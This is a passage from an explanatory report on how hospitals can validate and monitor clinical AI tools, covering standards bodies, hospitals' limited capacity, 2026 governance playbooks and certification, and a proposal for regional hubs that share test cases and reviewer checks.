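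These bodies largely agree on staged evidence, local testing and continued monitoring. The three plans add specific sample sizes and a minimum catch rate. Such numbers could give false confidence if hospitals copied them without thinking about their own patients. But a hospital that sets no numbers beforehand can call almost any result acceptable.

### Whether hospitals have the means

Evidence on hospitals' capacity to do this work is mostly indirect, but it suggests that many would struggle. The Coalition for Health AI said in 2024 that it did not expect all of its best-practice standards to be feasible yet. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reviewed how organisations look after AI models in use and found limited direct evidence of how they monitor, adapt and retire them. Meanwhile, physicians' use of AI is growing quickly. In an American Medical Association survey of 1,342 physicians, reported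 in March 2026, 81% said they used AI in clinical practice, up from 38% in 2023 (cited in Becker's Hospital Review, *Hackensack Meridian 1st system to earn Joint Commission AI certification*).

Health organisations are starting to get help with governing AI. The Coalition for Health AI (2026) released governance playbooks in May for organisations with any level of resources. In June, the Joint Commission (2026) launched a voluntary certification that covers a hospital's governance, training and monitoring. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey became the first health system to earn it. The certification does not validate individual tools, so a certified hospital may still have weak evidence about a particular product.

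Sharing the tests themselves would probably help small hospitals more. Tobey and colleagues describe a pilot by the Health AI Partnership, a group led by Duke University's health innovation institute, in which a central hub supports local organisations that cannot evaluate tools on their own. (Tobey sits on the partnership's leadership council.)

The work in the illustrative plans could be divided in a similar way. The developer would pay for the large silent trials and randomised trials, at several sites and with independent checkers. A regional hub would keep a bank of past cases with known answers and planted errors. Each hospital would then run a few hundred of its own cases through the tool, have its clinicians take the reviewer test, and audit a sample of final decisions. Even a small clinic could probably set aside an afternoon for each doctor to review 40 prepared cases, ten of which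 contain errors. Ten errors are too few to judge any one doctor, but 30 doctors across several clinics would together provide the 300 error reviews that the treatment plan needs.
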